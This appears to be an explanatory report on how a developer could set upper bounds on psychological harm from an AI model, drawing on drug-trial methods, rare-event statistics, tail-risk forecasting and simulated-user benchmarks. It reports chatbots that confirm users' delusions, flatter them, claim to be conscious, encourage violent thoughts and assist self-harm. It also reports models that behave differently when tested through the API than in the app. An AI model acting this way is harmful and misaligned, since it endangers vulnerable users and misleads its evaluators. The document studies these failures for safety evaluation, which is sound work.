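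In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked 625 regular ChatGPT users from more than thirty AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. The published p-value implies a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 0.17 standard deviations on this difference. The 14-day group also met other people more often. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for work and other practical tasks, so an assistant may affect people's social lives even when they don't treat it as a companion.

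A company can use this method to study people who have used an earlier version for years, without waiting years for a result. Its main weakness for setting an upper bound is selection bias, since Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those most attached to it. Removing AI may also not undo a lasting effect. Participants also knew which group they were in.

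Sycophantic AI can affect how people see their relationships without changing how much time they spend with other people. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 people to discuss personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or with no AI. After three weeks of conversations every other day, the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 in the neutral group. This group became more inclined to ask the AI for advice relative to friends and family, but spent as much time with other people as before.

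Some attachment may come with any pleasant daily routine. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial with 183 people in which word games were more habit-forming than an AI companion. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 students in which a chatbot reduced loneliness no more than writing a one-sentence journal. Students who texted a human stranger became less lonely and were the most likely to continue afterwards. A developer that compares its assistant only with no activity may attribute to the AI an effect that a word game would also have.

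Studies that last a year are mostly observational. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults for 12 months. Social use of chatbots predicted later emotional isolation, measured with a single question, but did not significantly predict a broader measure of social connection. People who felt less connected later used chatbots more, which supports the idea that loneliness causes some heavy use. Dropout is also a problem. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and reached only 439 of them about a year later. With 63% missing, a worst-case bound would cover most of the scale.

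### First doses of new drugs

Drug developers also have to choose a first exposure before they know how people will react. They traditionally begin with the no-observed-adverse-effect level, the highest dose at which animals showed no detectable harm. They convert that to a human dose and divide by a safety factor, often ten, in case people are more sensitive. They can instead start at the lowest dose expected to have any biological effect in humans. *Determination of starting dose of the T cell-redirecting bispecific antibody ERY974* used both methods for a cancer drug. The animal data with a tenfold safety factor gave 3.2 billionths of a gram per kilogram of body weight, the minimal-effect method gave 4.9, and the developers chose 3.

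In 2006, a much larger safety margin failed in a trial of TGN1412, an antibody designed to activate immune cells called T cells. Monkeys had tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram, and six healthy volunteers in London received 0.1, a dose 500 times lower (Attarwala, *TGN1412*, 2010). Within minutes, all six began to suffer a massive release of inflammatory molecules, and several of their organs failed. Staff had dosed the volunteers one after another at short intervals, and the last received the drug after the first had begun to react.

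*Beyond Body Weight* attributes the failure to the drug's target being distributed differently on human and monkey T cells, which produced a different kind of response. A safety factor allows for people being more sensitive than animals, but it offers little protection when people react in a way the animals could not. The company has a similar problem if it tests only stable adults, because a person prone to mania may respond to flattery in a way that stable adults would not, however much they received.

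Short trials can miss harms that appear later, as happened with fialuridine, a hepatitis B treatment that Attarwala also describes. It looked safe in pilot studies lasting two and four weeks, but in the thirteenth week of the next trial, a patient developed liver failure. The researchers stopped the treatment at once, but seven more patients fell ill and five people died. The chatbot trials by Kirk, Fang and Fréget and their colleagues all lasted about four weeks, so they would have missed any harm that takes three months to appear.

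European regulators responded to TGN1412 by requiring developers of high-risk biological drugs to start at the minimal-effect dose and to treat one volunteer before the rest. They tightened the rules again after a volunteer died in a French trial in 2016. *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018* notes that researchers had already tested other drugs of the same type in people, but those tests had not revealed the danger.

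### What a chatbot trial can borrow

The company can start with a low dose and increase it in steps. It might begin with 20 healthy adults who use the assistant for ten minutes a day for a week, continue with 200 people for a month, and then recruit 2,000 for six months. Between steps it should wait and check for delayed effects. Increasing the setting gradually from 0 is useful when the effect peaks at a middle setting, because the trial reaches 0.5 before 1.0. But a mild effect at the highest setting doesn't show that every lower setting is safe.

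Before anyone takes part, it should also write down what would stop the trial. For example, the trial could stop if any participant develops delusional ideas about the assistant, or if average depression scores are 0.1 standard deviations worse than in the control group. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button to end a conversation and report harm, but people used it only for technical problems. Someone who is becoming delusional or dependent may not see any harm to report, so researchers would also have to contact participants regularly and, ideally, people close to them. The same precautions can continue in a staged release.

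The safety factor is much harder to borrow, because researchers have no agreed unit of dose for conversation. Unlike a milligram, a steering strength of 0.5 has a meaning only for one vector in one model, and a strength of 0 is that model's ordinary behaviour, which already has some effect. Minutes of use are easy to compare but may be the wrong measure. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, the fall in loneliness did not depend on how many minutes a day people had used AI but was larger among those who had held an account for longer. Account length was not randomly assigned, so early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways. Still, a company that limited daily minutes to a tenth of those tested could not assume it had reduced the effect tenfold.

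Chatbot users also choose how much they use the chatbot. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, people with more separation distress were more likely to want AI companionship in future, so attachment caused by earlier use may lead to more use. The company should therefore state its bound for a particular strength, subject, daily duration and number of weeks, and record how far real use exceeds them. A bound from four weeks of ten-minute conversations would not cover a user who talks with the assistant for three hours every night.

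## Bounding rare psychiatric harm

The company's psychiatric claim is that there will be at most one additional episode per 100,000 users in a year. A trial of a few thousand people would probably include no additional episodes, whether or not the claim is true. Surgeons have the same problem when a new operation has had no complications so far, and statisticians have worked out how common complications could still be.

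### When a trial finds no cases

Suppose that each of n participants independently has a probability p of becoming psychotic during a trial. The probability that one person stays well is 1 − p, and the probability that all of them do is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this falls to 5%, because with any higher risk a trial without cases would have been even less likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

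Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons for any series of more than 30 patients. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback) describes it as very accurate for large samples.

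The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues had 2,028 participants. If researchers ran a trial of that size and saw no cases of psychosis, the upper bound on the risk would be 3/2,028, or about 0.15%. Among 100 million users, that is about 148,000 people. Ruling out a risk above one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 participants, and more if any of them developed psychosis.

| Cases seen | 95% upper bound | Participants needed to rule out more than 1 in 100,000 |
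|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 474,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 1.05 million |

The bound covers only the length of the trial. If the risk stayed the same from month to month, a four-week bound of 0.15% would become about 1.9% over a year, and it would be higher still if the harm took months to develop. Researchers also can't make up for a shortage of people by counting conversations. If 2,028 people had 20 conversations each, this would seem to tighten the bound to 3/40,560, but one person's conversations are not independent, because someone who has stayed well through 19 of them is probably not susceptible to harm from the twentieth.

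*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several of these bounds gives a more pessimistic result than the 5% level implies. For example, the company might calculate 3/n separately for psychosis, mania and suicidal crisis and add the results to get 9/n. But if nobody in the trial had any of the three, 3/n is already a valid bound on the risk of having at least one of them.

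### People whom a trial leaves out

Researchers would want to exclude people with a history of psychosis from such a trial, although these people may be the most likely to be harmed. For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They identified 28 patients whose psychotic symptoms had worsened with chatbot use, 25 of whom had a history of taking psychiatric medication.

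Suppose that 20% of the company's users have taken such medication and would account for 25 in every 28 cases, but that a trial accepts only people who have never taken it. If no cases occurred among 2,028 participants, there could still be up to about 118,000 cases among the 80 million users who resemble them. Those would be only 3 in every 28 cases, so the total could be about 1.1 million, more than seven times the figure from the simple rule.

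The true correction is probably smaller. Everyone in the Vanderbilt records was a mental-health patient, and most such patients have taken medication at some point, including 16 of the 17 psychotic patients whose chatbot use seemed harmless. But a developer who assumes nothing about the excluded people has no useful bound, since all 20 million could fall ill.

### Illness that would have happened anyway

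Some people in a year-long trial of 300,000 would have a first episode of psychosis even if the assistant were harmless. About 1.5 to 3.5% of people meet the criteria for a psychotic disorder at some point in their lives. If first episodes are spread evenly over 60 years, about 25 to 58 per 100,000 people have one each year. The trial would therefore include about 75 to 175 first episodes, and the company's 100 million users would have about 25,000 to 58,000 in a year.

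Most of those users would have talked with the assistant in the week before they fell ill, because the company's figure includes only people who use it every week. Newspapers could print thousands of accurate stories about people who became psychotic soon after using the assistant, even if it had caused none of the illnesses.

Researchers need a comparison group to find the additional cases. With a background rate of 25 per 100,000 and two groups of n people, one with the assistant and one without, the standard error of the difference between their rates is √(2 × 0.00025/n). If the observed rates are equal, the one-sided 95% bound on the excess is 1.645 times this standard error. For that bound to equal one in 100,000, each group needs about 13.5 million people, or 27 million in all.

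The company could get a cruder bound without a comparison group by counting every case as caused by the assistant. If it followed 300,000 users of an earlier version for a year and found 75 first episodes of psychosis, the upper bound, allowing for chance, would be about 91 cases, or 30 per 100,000. The assistant cannot have caused more cases than occurred, so this bound doesn't depend on a theory of what causes psychosis. It does require that the researchers find every case and that the new version be no more harmful than the old one. The bound is also 30 times the limit in the company's claim, and including relapses, mania and suicidal crises would raise it further.

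### Forecasting rare replies from small tests

A developer cannot recruit 27 million people before release, but it can send a model millions of test messages. Millions may still be too few, because users of a popular assistant send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to use a small test to estimate how bad the worst replies will be across far more conversations.

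Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query (a message to the model) can receive a safe reply 9,999 times and a harmful one the next time. A test that records one reply per query will usually miss this. Jones and colleagues instead estimate the probability of a bad reply to each query, and study how the highest probabilities grow as the number of queries rises:

1. Collect a sample of queries, such as 1,000, like those that users will send.
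2. For each query, estimate the probability p of a bad reply, either by generating many replies or by calculating how likely the model is to write one particular bad reply.
3. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and spreads out the very small values.
4. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
5. Fit a straight line to these ten points and extend it to rarer queries.

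The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, for which the points in step 4 fall on a line.

In the invented example below, a developer has tested 1,000 queries. The riskiest 1 in 100 has a 10⁻⁸ probability of getting a bad reply, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ probability. The exponent has halved, and if the trend follows a straight line, it halves again with every further tenfold increase in queries.

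| Number of queries | Chance of a bad reply to the riskiest one | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |
| 1 million | About 1 in 3 | Forecast |

A developer who had read one reply to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50, so the forecasts outside that range must often have been wrong by several orders of magnitude.

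The method underestimated the true risk 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, underestimated it 72% of the time. A 95% upper bound can be too low at most 5% of the time, so a developer would have to add a margin before using either forecast as a bound. Multiplying by ten might not be enough, since 28% of the forecasts were off by more than a factor of ten in either direction.

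The forecasts also covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. If the company's users each send ten messages a week, they send a billion in total, a million times as many as in a test of 1,000. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue that far but have not checked, because generating the true answer would take too much compute. They drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source. Real users may start asking about things that no tester thought of, and the line would then describe a different set of queries from the ones users send.

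Step 2 takes many samples when bad replies are rare, so for most of their tests Jones and colleagues instead measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of any harmful reply with fewer samples. They use a steering vector to make an unsafe version of the model, collect its replies, and weight each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. For example, if 50 of 500 replies from the unsafe version are harmful and the original was 1,000 times less likely to write each of them, the estimate for the original is 50/500 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model.

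They found that checking only one reply per request can greatly understate a model's risk. The most likely reply from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, was harmful for 1.6% of 313 dangerous requests. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests received at least one harmful reply. Rewording a request without changing its meaning could also shift the risk by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, the probability of a harmful reply went from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A developer therefore has to sample many wordings as well as many replies.

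Angell and colleagues also measured sycophancy, which is closer to the company's concern, but only on 20 leading questions and two small models. All their tests used single messages. Extending the method to long conversations, such as those in *Lost in Delusion*, would require a simulated user.

### From a bad reply to a person who falls ill

Both methods bound what a model writes but not how it affects the reader. Suppose the company showed that at most one message in a million confirms a delusion. With a billion messages a week, its users would receive up to 1,000 such messages a week. If every one led to a psychotic episode, there would be up to 52,000 episodes a year, and if one in 1,000 did, there would be up to 52. The company hasn't measured how likely such a message is to lead to an episode, and it cannot ethically run the experiment needed to find out.

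A person could also become ill without receiving any reply that a tester would mark as bad. For example, someone with bipolar disorder who stays up for three nights planning a business with a helpful assistant may become manic from lack of sleep. So even if the company knew how often bad replies make people ill, an upper bound on the rate of bad replies would not give it an upper bound on harm. The bound on bad replies is still useful for comparing two versions of a model, provided that the replies testers count are among those that cause harm.

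### What the available counts measure

Researchers and companies have also looked for harm among people who already use chatbots. Bergson and colleagues searched clinical notes for words related to AI, kept the patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, and had two raters classify each patient's chatbot use. *Aarhus University's New research* describes a Danish team's search of psychiatric records for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings of both.

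In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used a language model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. OpenAI published its estimates for ChatGPT in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). In 2025 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander asked readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, whether anyone close to them had shown signs of AI psychosis, and he reported the results in *In Search Of AI Psychosis*.

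| Source | Cases and denominator | Share | Period | What counts as a case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bergson and colleagues | 28 of 215,712 mental-health patients | 0.013% | 40 months | Psychosis that worsened with chatbot use |
| Aarhus University | 38 of 53,974 psychiatric patients | 0.07% | 33 months | Any apparent harm to mental health (delusions in 11 patients) |
| Sharma and colleagues | About 1,140 of 1.5 million conversations | 0.076% | 8 days | Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality |
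| OpenAI | Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 1 week | Possible signs of psychosis or mania |
| Astral Codex Ten | 77 of an assumed 623,400 relatives, friends and colleagues | 0.012% | About a year | Signs that a reader had noticed |

Three of these shares are about 0.07% and the other two are close to 0.01%, but the agreement is a coincidence. Bergson and colleagues write that their 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's estimates of 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages, but only theirs is a share of patients over more than three years.

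Comparing the figures would require converting them all to one unit, such as additional cases per 100,000 users per year. Converting OpenAI's weekly share requires knowing whether the same people show signs every week. If they do, 0.07% of users are affected in a year, or 70,000 of the company's 100 million. If different people show signs each week, the figure is 52 times higher, about 3.6 million.

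Sharma and colleagues counted conversations, so converting their rate to a share of users depends on how the affected conversations are distributed among users. Suppose everyone has ten conversations a week. If each affected conversation belongs to a different user, 0.76% of users have one in that week. If all the affected conversations belong to a few users who have no other kind, the share is 0.076%. In OpenAI's figures, the share of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania is seven times the share of messages with such signs.

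A different problem with the two hospital studies is that nobody knows how many of the patients used chatbots or how many harmed patients went unrecorded. If a quarter of the Vanderbilt patients used them and staff recorded one case in ten, the rate among chatbot users would be 40 times the published one, or about 0.5%. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish study, calls its 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg", though he also thinks that part of the rise in such notes over time came from staff becoming more aware of chatbots. But psychiatric patients are probably at higher risk than the general public, so even a corrected rate would be too high for the company's users as a whole.

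The definitions of a case differ just as much. Sharma and colleagues rated a conversation as having severe potential for reality distortion if the assistant confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information, which may have nothing to do with mental illness. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief or acted on it. They regard this as a minimum because a user who acts on bad advice may never return to mention it.

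OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially, and that catching enough real cases means tolerating some false alarms. When a condition is rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases. Suppose that 100 in a million users are psychotic, and that a classifier detects 90 of them and wrongly flags one healthy user in 1,000. It will flag about 1,090 people, of whom 92% are healthy. A classifier that wrongly flagged 7 healthy users in 10,000 would produce OpenAI's figure of 0.07% even if no user were ill. The estimate could also be too low, because some people don't reveal their symptoms to a chatbot.

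Alexander's survey has the only denominator that includes people who are neither patients nor known users. He assumed that each of his 4,156 respondents knew about 150 people well enough to notice if they became psychotic. That gives a rate of about one in 8,000, which he rounded to one in 10,000 per year. To check the method, he asked how many of the same people were identical twins or were named Michael, and the answers came close to the known rates. But respondents are more likely to know a colleague's name than to know that he has become delusional. If they would have noticed psychosis in only 30 of the 150, the rate would be five times as high, about one in 1,600.

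He then read the descriptions of 60 cases. In 19, the person already had a psychotic illness, and in another 19 they had a major risk factor such as drug use. Sixteen people had acquired strange ideas but otherwise lived normally. The remaining six had no known history and had become fully psychotic. Counting only cases like these six, Alexander puts the rate at about one in 100,000 a year. That would be 1,000 of the company's users a year, exactly the limit in its claim. With so few cases, the true rate could be about twice as high by chance alone. Alexander offers both of his rates as order-of-magnitude estimates, and the company should treat them the same way.

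### Causing an illness and making it worse

None of these counts compares people with what would have happened to them without a chatbot, which is what the company's claim requires. A useful set of distinctions comes from John Torous of Harvard Medical School and two co-authors, whose typology *Harvard Gazette's What to make of AI psychosis (2026)* describes. Bergson and colleagues applied it to the Vanderbilt patients:

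- A catalyst brings on symptoms in someone who was healthy (3 of the 28 patients).
- An amplifier worsens symptoms that already exist by confirming distorted ideas (18 patients).
- A co-author develops a harmful story with the user over many exchanges (none).
- An object is what the delusion is about, as when a patient believes that the chatbot is in love with him (6 patients).

One patient fitted none of the four categories. The raters agreed on 83% of the classifications and a third person settled the rest, but nobody has validated the scheme clinically.

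The company's claim covers every additional episode that needs emergency care, so counting only the catalysts could miss some. Suppose a woman's mild paranoia would have stayed mild, but a chatbot confirms it and she ends up in hospital. Her episode is additional, even though the chatbot did not cause her paranoia. If a man would have been in hospital that week anyway, his episode doesn't count as additional, even if his delusion is about the chatbot. The Vanderbilt patients could have had between 3 and 21 additional episodes, depending on how many of the 18 amplified cases would have stayed out of hospital without the chatbot. This range assumes that the raters classified the catalysts correctly and that the object cases would have happened regardless.

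The count also depends on the period it covers. If a chatbot brings on an episode that would otherwise have come 18 months later, it adds one case to the company's 12-month total but none to a five-year total. The earlier onset may still do lasting damage to the person's education or career, which a count of episodes would not show.

At the rates in the claim, a doctor could not tell which cases the assistant caused. If 25 in 100,000 users would have become psychotic anyway and the assistant causes one more case, there are 26 patients. All of them used the assistant, and any of them may have talked with it about their delusions. The extra case can be detected only by comparing the users with a similar group without the assistant, which had 25 cases.

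### The dispute over new-onset cases

Psychiatrists disagree about whether a chatbot can cause psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. Torous told Harvard Gazette that he expected a wave of patients when he began reading about AI psychosis, but it never came. According to Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii trag un semnal de alarmă*, a Romanian news report, Hamilton Morrin of King's College London reviewed 20 media accounts and concluded that chatbots may amplify delusions, especially in people already vulnerable to psychosis. He considers it unclear whether chatbots can cause psychosis in people without that vulnerability. He also found no evidence linking chatbots to other psychotic symptoms, such as hallucinations, which one might expect if chatbots were causing the whole illness.

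*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented case on the other side. A 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. Her doctors had her chat logs. According to Antena 3's *O tânără, cadru medical, a ajuns la psihiatrie*, lead author Joseph Pierre said the idea first appeared during a night of immersive use and had no precursor. The chatbot at first told her it could not replace her brother, but later encouraged her belief that he had left a digital trace.

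She also had depression, anxiety and ADHD, took antidepressants and prescribed stimulants, and had recently worked a 36-hour shift. Amandeep Jutla, a neuropsychiatrist at Columbia University, told the same reporters that the chatbot was unlikely to have been the only cause. His colleague Paul Appelbaum said it can be hard to tell a trigger from an amplifier in a single case. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. His episode, however, had begun with drugs. The review *The Parallel Consultation* concludes that such evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause psychosis or make it worse.

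Part of the disagreement is about the word "vulnerable". If everyone who becomes psychotic must have been vulnerable beforehand, no observation could count against the sceptics, because no case could involve a person who was not vulnerable. Many people with early signs of psychosis never develop the full illness. If a chatbot causes one of them to develop it, that person is an additional case, however vulnerable he was. This group is important because, in the Vanderbilt figures, 17 of the 28 patients (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 whose chatbot use was harmless. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, suggested in *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) that people at this stage are looking for explanations of strange new experiences, and a chatbot can always provide one. Another possible explanation is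 that doctors ask new patients more questions about chatbots.

The absence of a wave of new cases is good evidence against a large effect but weak evidence against a small one. A clinic that normally sees 200 people a year with a first episode of psychosis would see 400 if chatbots had doubled the rate, and its staff would almost certainly notice. If chatbots had raised the rate by 4%, the increase that the company's limit allows, the clinic would see 8 more people, while the yearly number already varies by about 14 in either direction by chance. Torous and his colleagues would see nothing unusual in their clinics, even though there would be 1,000 additional cases among 100 million users.

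## Using models of people when people cannot be exposed

The company cannot ethically confirm people's delusions to see how often they become ill, or try to talk volunteers into suicide or terrorism, so researchers use stand-ins. The most common is a simulated user, a language model that plays the part of a person. Researchers also replay messages from real people, or train a program to predict human choices and then search for inputs that mislead it.

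Researchers can use a simulated user to test how an assistant replies to someone in a crisis, but not how the reply would affect that person, because the simulated user is a language model and does not become ill.

### How a test with simulated users works

*Lost in Delusion* describes a procedure with most of the steps that researchers now use:

1. Write the personas. The researchers took common vulnerabilities, triggers and paths of escalation from 40 reports of real cases. A language model recombined them into 30 fictional people. Some believed that the chatbot was sentient, some depended on it emotionally, and others thought they had a spiritual mission.
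2. Plan the conversation. Over 16 messages, the user moves from small talk through mild and moderate distress to four messages about suicide, self-harm or harming others.
3. Add a control. Each persona also has a conversation with the same distress but no delusion, which shows how much the delusion changes the replies.
4. Run the conversations. One language model writes the user's messages and the model under test answers them.
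5. Grade every reply. Another language model scores whether the reply confirms the delusion, enables harm or directs the user to help.
6. Check the simulated user and the grader against human judgement.

For the last step, two raters with clinical psychology training read a sample of the simulated users' messages. Their agreement with the plan was 0.81 for the level of distress and 0.57 for the presence of a delusion, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Five trained annotators also scored 180 of the chatbots' replies, and their agreement with the grader ranged from 0.72 to 0.82 on the three safety measures. These checks show that the simulated users mostly followed the plan, but not that a person with delusions would write the same things.

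### How models have scored

*The Psychogenic Machine* introduced an earlier test, Psychosis-bench, for which a clinician wrote all the user's messages in advance. Its 16 conversations come in pairs, with the user stating the delusion and the harmful plan openly in one version and disguising them as ordinary requests in the other. A reply scores 0 for challenging the delusion, 1 for carrying on without confirming or denying it, and 2 for agreeing with it. Eight models averaged 0.91 and did worse on the disguised versions. In 51 of the resulting 128 conversations, the model never suggested that the user seek help.

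Spiral-Bench, created by the researcher Sam Paech, simulates a user whose messages depend on what the tested model says. According to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*, the language model Kimi K2 plays a trusting "seeker" who may chase conspiracy theories or show signs of mania. GPT-5 grades the tested model's replies, and the model receives a safety score from 0 to 100.

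| Test | User's messages per conversation | Safest result | Least safe result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis-bench, 2025 (0–2, lower is safer) | 12 | Claude Sonnet 4: 0.26 | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 1.34 |
| Spiral-Bench, 2025 (0–100, higher is safer) | 20 | GPT-5: 87 | DeepSeek-R1: 22.4 |
| *Lost in Delusion*, 2026 (share of replies that confirm a delusion at least partly) | 16 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5: under 5% | Three small open models: 53–61% |

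In the control conversations of the 2026 test, every model stayed below 6%, so the small models' failures came from the delusion, not the distress. Models recognised distress about equally often with or without a delusion, but a delusion made them up to 4.5 times less likely to direct the user to help. Instructing a model to assess the user's distress before replying did not solve the problem, but telling it to look for delusions and how to respond to them reduced the number of confirming replies.

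Even the safest result implies many bad replies at the company's scale. If 70,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week and each sends ten messages, a rate of 5% would produce 35,000 confirming replies that week. The company could use this figure as an upper bound only if its real users resembled the simulated ones.

### What the scores depend on

The choice of persona can change which models look safe. *AI Induced Psychosis* reports that Claude 4 Sonnet did poorly on Spiral-Bench but quite well with a different set of simulated users. Results also depend on which language model plays the user. Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, kept GPT-5.5 as the assistant on 375 business tasks and changed only the simulated user, which moved the average score by 15.2 points. The simulated users' most common fault was giving information before the assistant asked for it. In a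 mental-health test, this fault could make a model look safer than it is, because a delusion is easier to recognise when the user states it at once than when they hint at it for weeks.

Short or fixed conversations can also hide failures. In *SPINE* (2026), a simulated user with a mistaken belief argued with a model for up to 25 turns. The share of answers in which models gave in to the user kept rising after the fifth turn, and simulated users that adapted their tactics exposed more failures than fixed scripts did. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) tested 15 models over 30 simulated days in which the user approaches a first psychotic episode. Four evaluators read the conversations and found four patterns in how the models' behaviour developed, each of which could cause harm in a different way, and a single average score would hide these differences.

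Most tests use a model's API, the connection for programmers, whereas the public uses an app. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), research assistants pasted Kimi K2's messages into ChatGPT by hand and compared the replies with those from the API. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the app. GPT-5 showed a smaller difference in the opposite direction, so no fixed correction would work for both. When the researchers repeated the test two months later, the same API model behaved in the opposite way. The company should therefore test the finished product, including its memory and filters, and repeat the test after every update.

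Graders also introduce error, although language models can grade about as well as people. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, had two people and several language models judge 64 replies to messages based on clinical descriptions of psychosis. Agreement was 0.80 between the two people and 0.75 between the best language model and the people's joint verdict. A majority vote of several models did no better.

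Agreement between graders does not establish what a good reply is, and tests differ on this. Psychosis-bench gives its best score to a reply that challenges the delusion. Reese and colleagues, who wrote their criteria with psychologists and psychiatrists, count a challenge as a fault because it may lead the user to look for more reasons to believe the delusion. A change that improves a model's result on one test could therefore worsen its result on the other. Before running either test, the developer should ask clinicians how the model should reply. It should then report the separate measures as well as any total.

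### Comparing simulations with real conversations

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them. The language model Gemini 3 labelled the messages for 28 kinds of behaviour, such as a chatbot claiming to be conscious. Its agreement with human annotators was 0.57, close to the 0.61 among the annotators. The model was much less accurate for some labels than for others. People confirmed 69 of the 81 messages it flagged as suicidal, but only 82 of the 133 it flagged as violent.

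The logs support the choice of themes in the simulations. All 19 people treated their chatbot as conscious and expressed friendship or love for it, and more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. But the real conversations developed at a very different pace from the simulated ones.

| | Simulation in *Lost in Delusion* | Logs from 19 people |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations per person | 1 | About 250 on average |
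| Messages per person, including replies | 32 | About 20,600 on average |
| User's messages about suicide, self-harm or violence | 25% | At most 0.07% |

The percentage for the logs includes only messages that Gemini 3 flagged and people confirmed, so it leaves out any that Gemini 3 missed. Even so, the simulated users reach a crisis hundreds of times more often per message than the real users did. This makes testing faster, but a safeguard that notices a sudden crisis may miss one that develops over months. Half of the real conversations had 14 messages or fewer, which is shorter than a typical test. The build-up happened across hundreds of conversations, which a test of one conversation cannot reproduce.

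When users in the logs expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. It also encouraged or helped with self-harm after about 10% of suicidal messages. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. The 19 people are not typical users, since they came forward because of harm, and it is unclear from their logs whether they would have become deluded without a chatbot. Moore told Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, that studying real users' data was the natural next step after his team's simulations.

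The team then turned the logs into a test of newer models, *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026). It gives a model part of a real conversation, up to one of the user's messages, and grades the model's reply. It then discards the reply and repeats the process at the user's next message, using the original conversation. The main test uses 589 extracts from 18 people's conversations. GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming to be conscious, in 15.6% of its replies. The figure was 64.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 70% for a version of Grok 4.20.

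When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% after the researchers added 350 earlier messages. Those messages are less than 2% of what the average person in the logs exchanged with a chatbot, so the failure rate after months of use may be higher still.

Replay can also understate a model's behaviour for other reasons. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, and 86.2% of the originals showed delusional behaviour. When the researchers ran GPT-4o again on the same extracts, the rate fell to 50.3%. Some fall was likely because they had deliberately chosen harmful extracts, but the replay also lacked the product's hidden instructions and its memory of other conversations. To allow for these differences, the company could multiply its own replay result by 86.2/50.3, or about 1.7, which would turn a rate of 10%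 into 17%. The true correction for another product could be larger.

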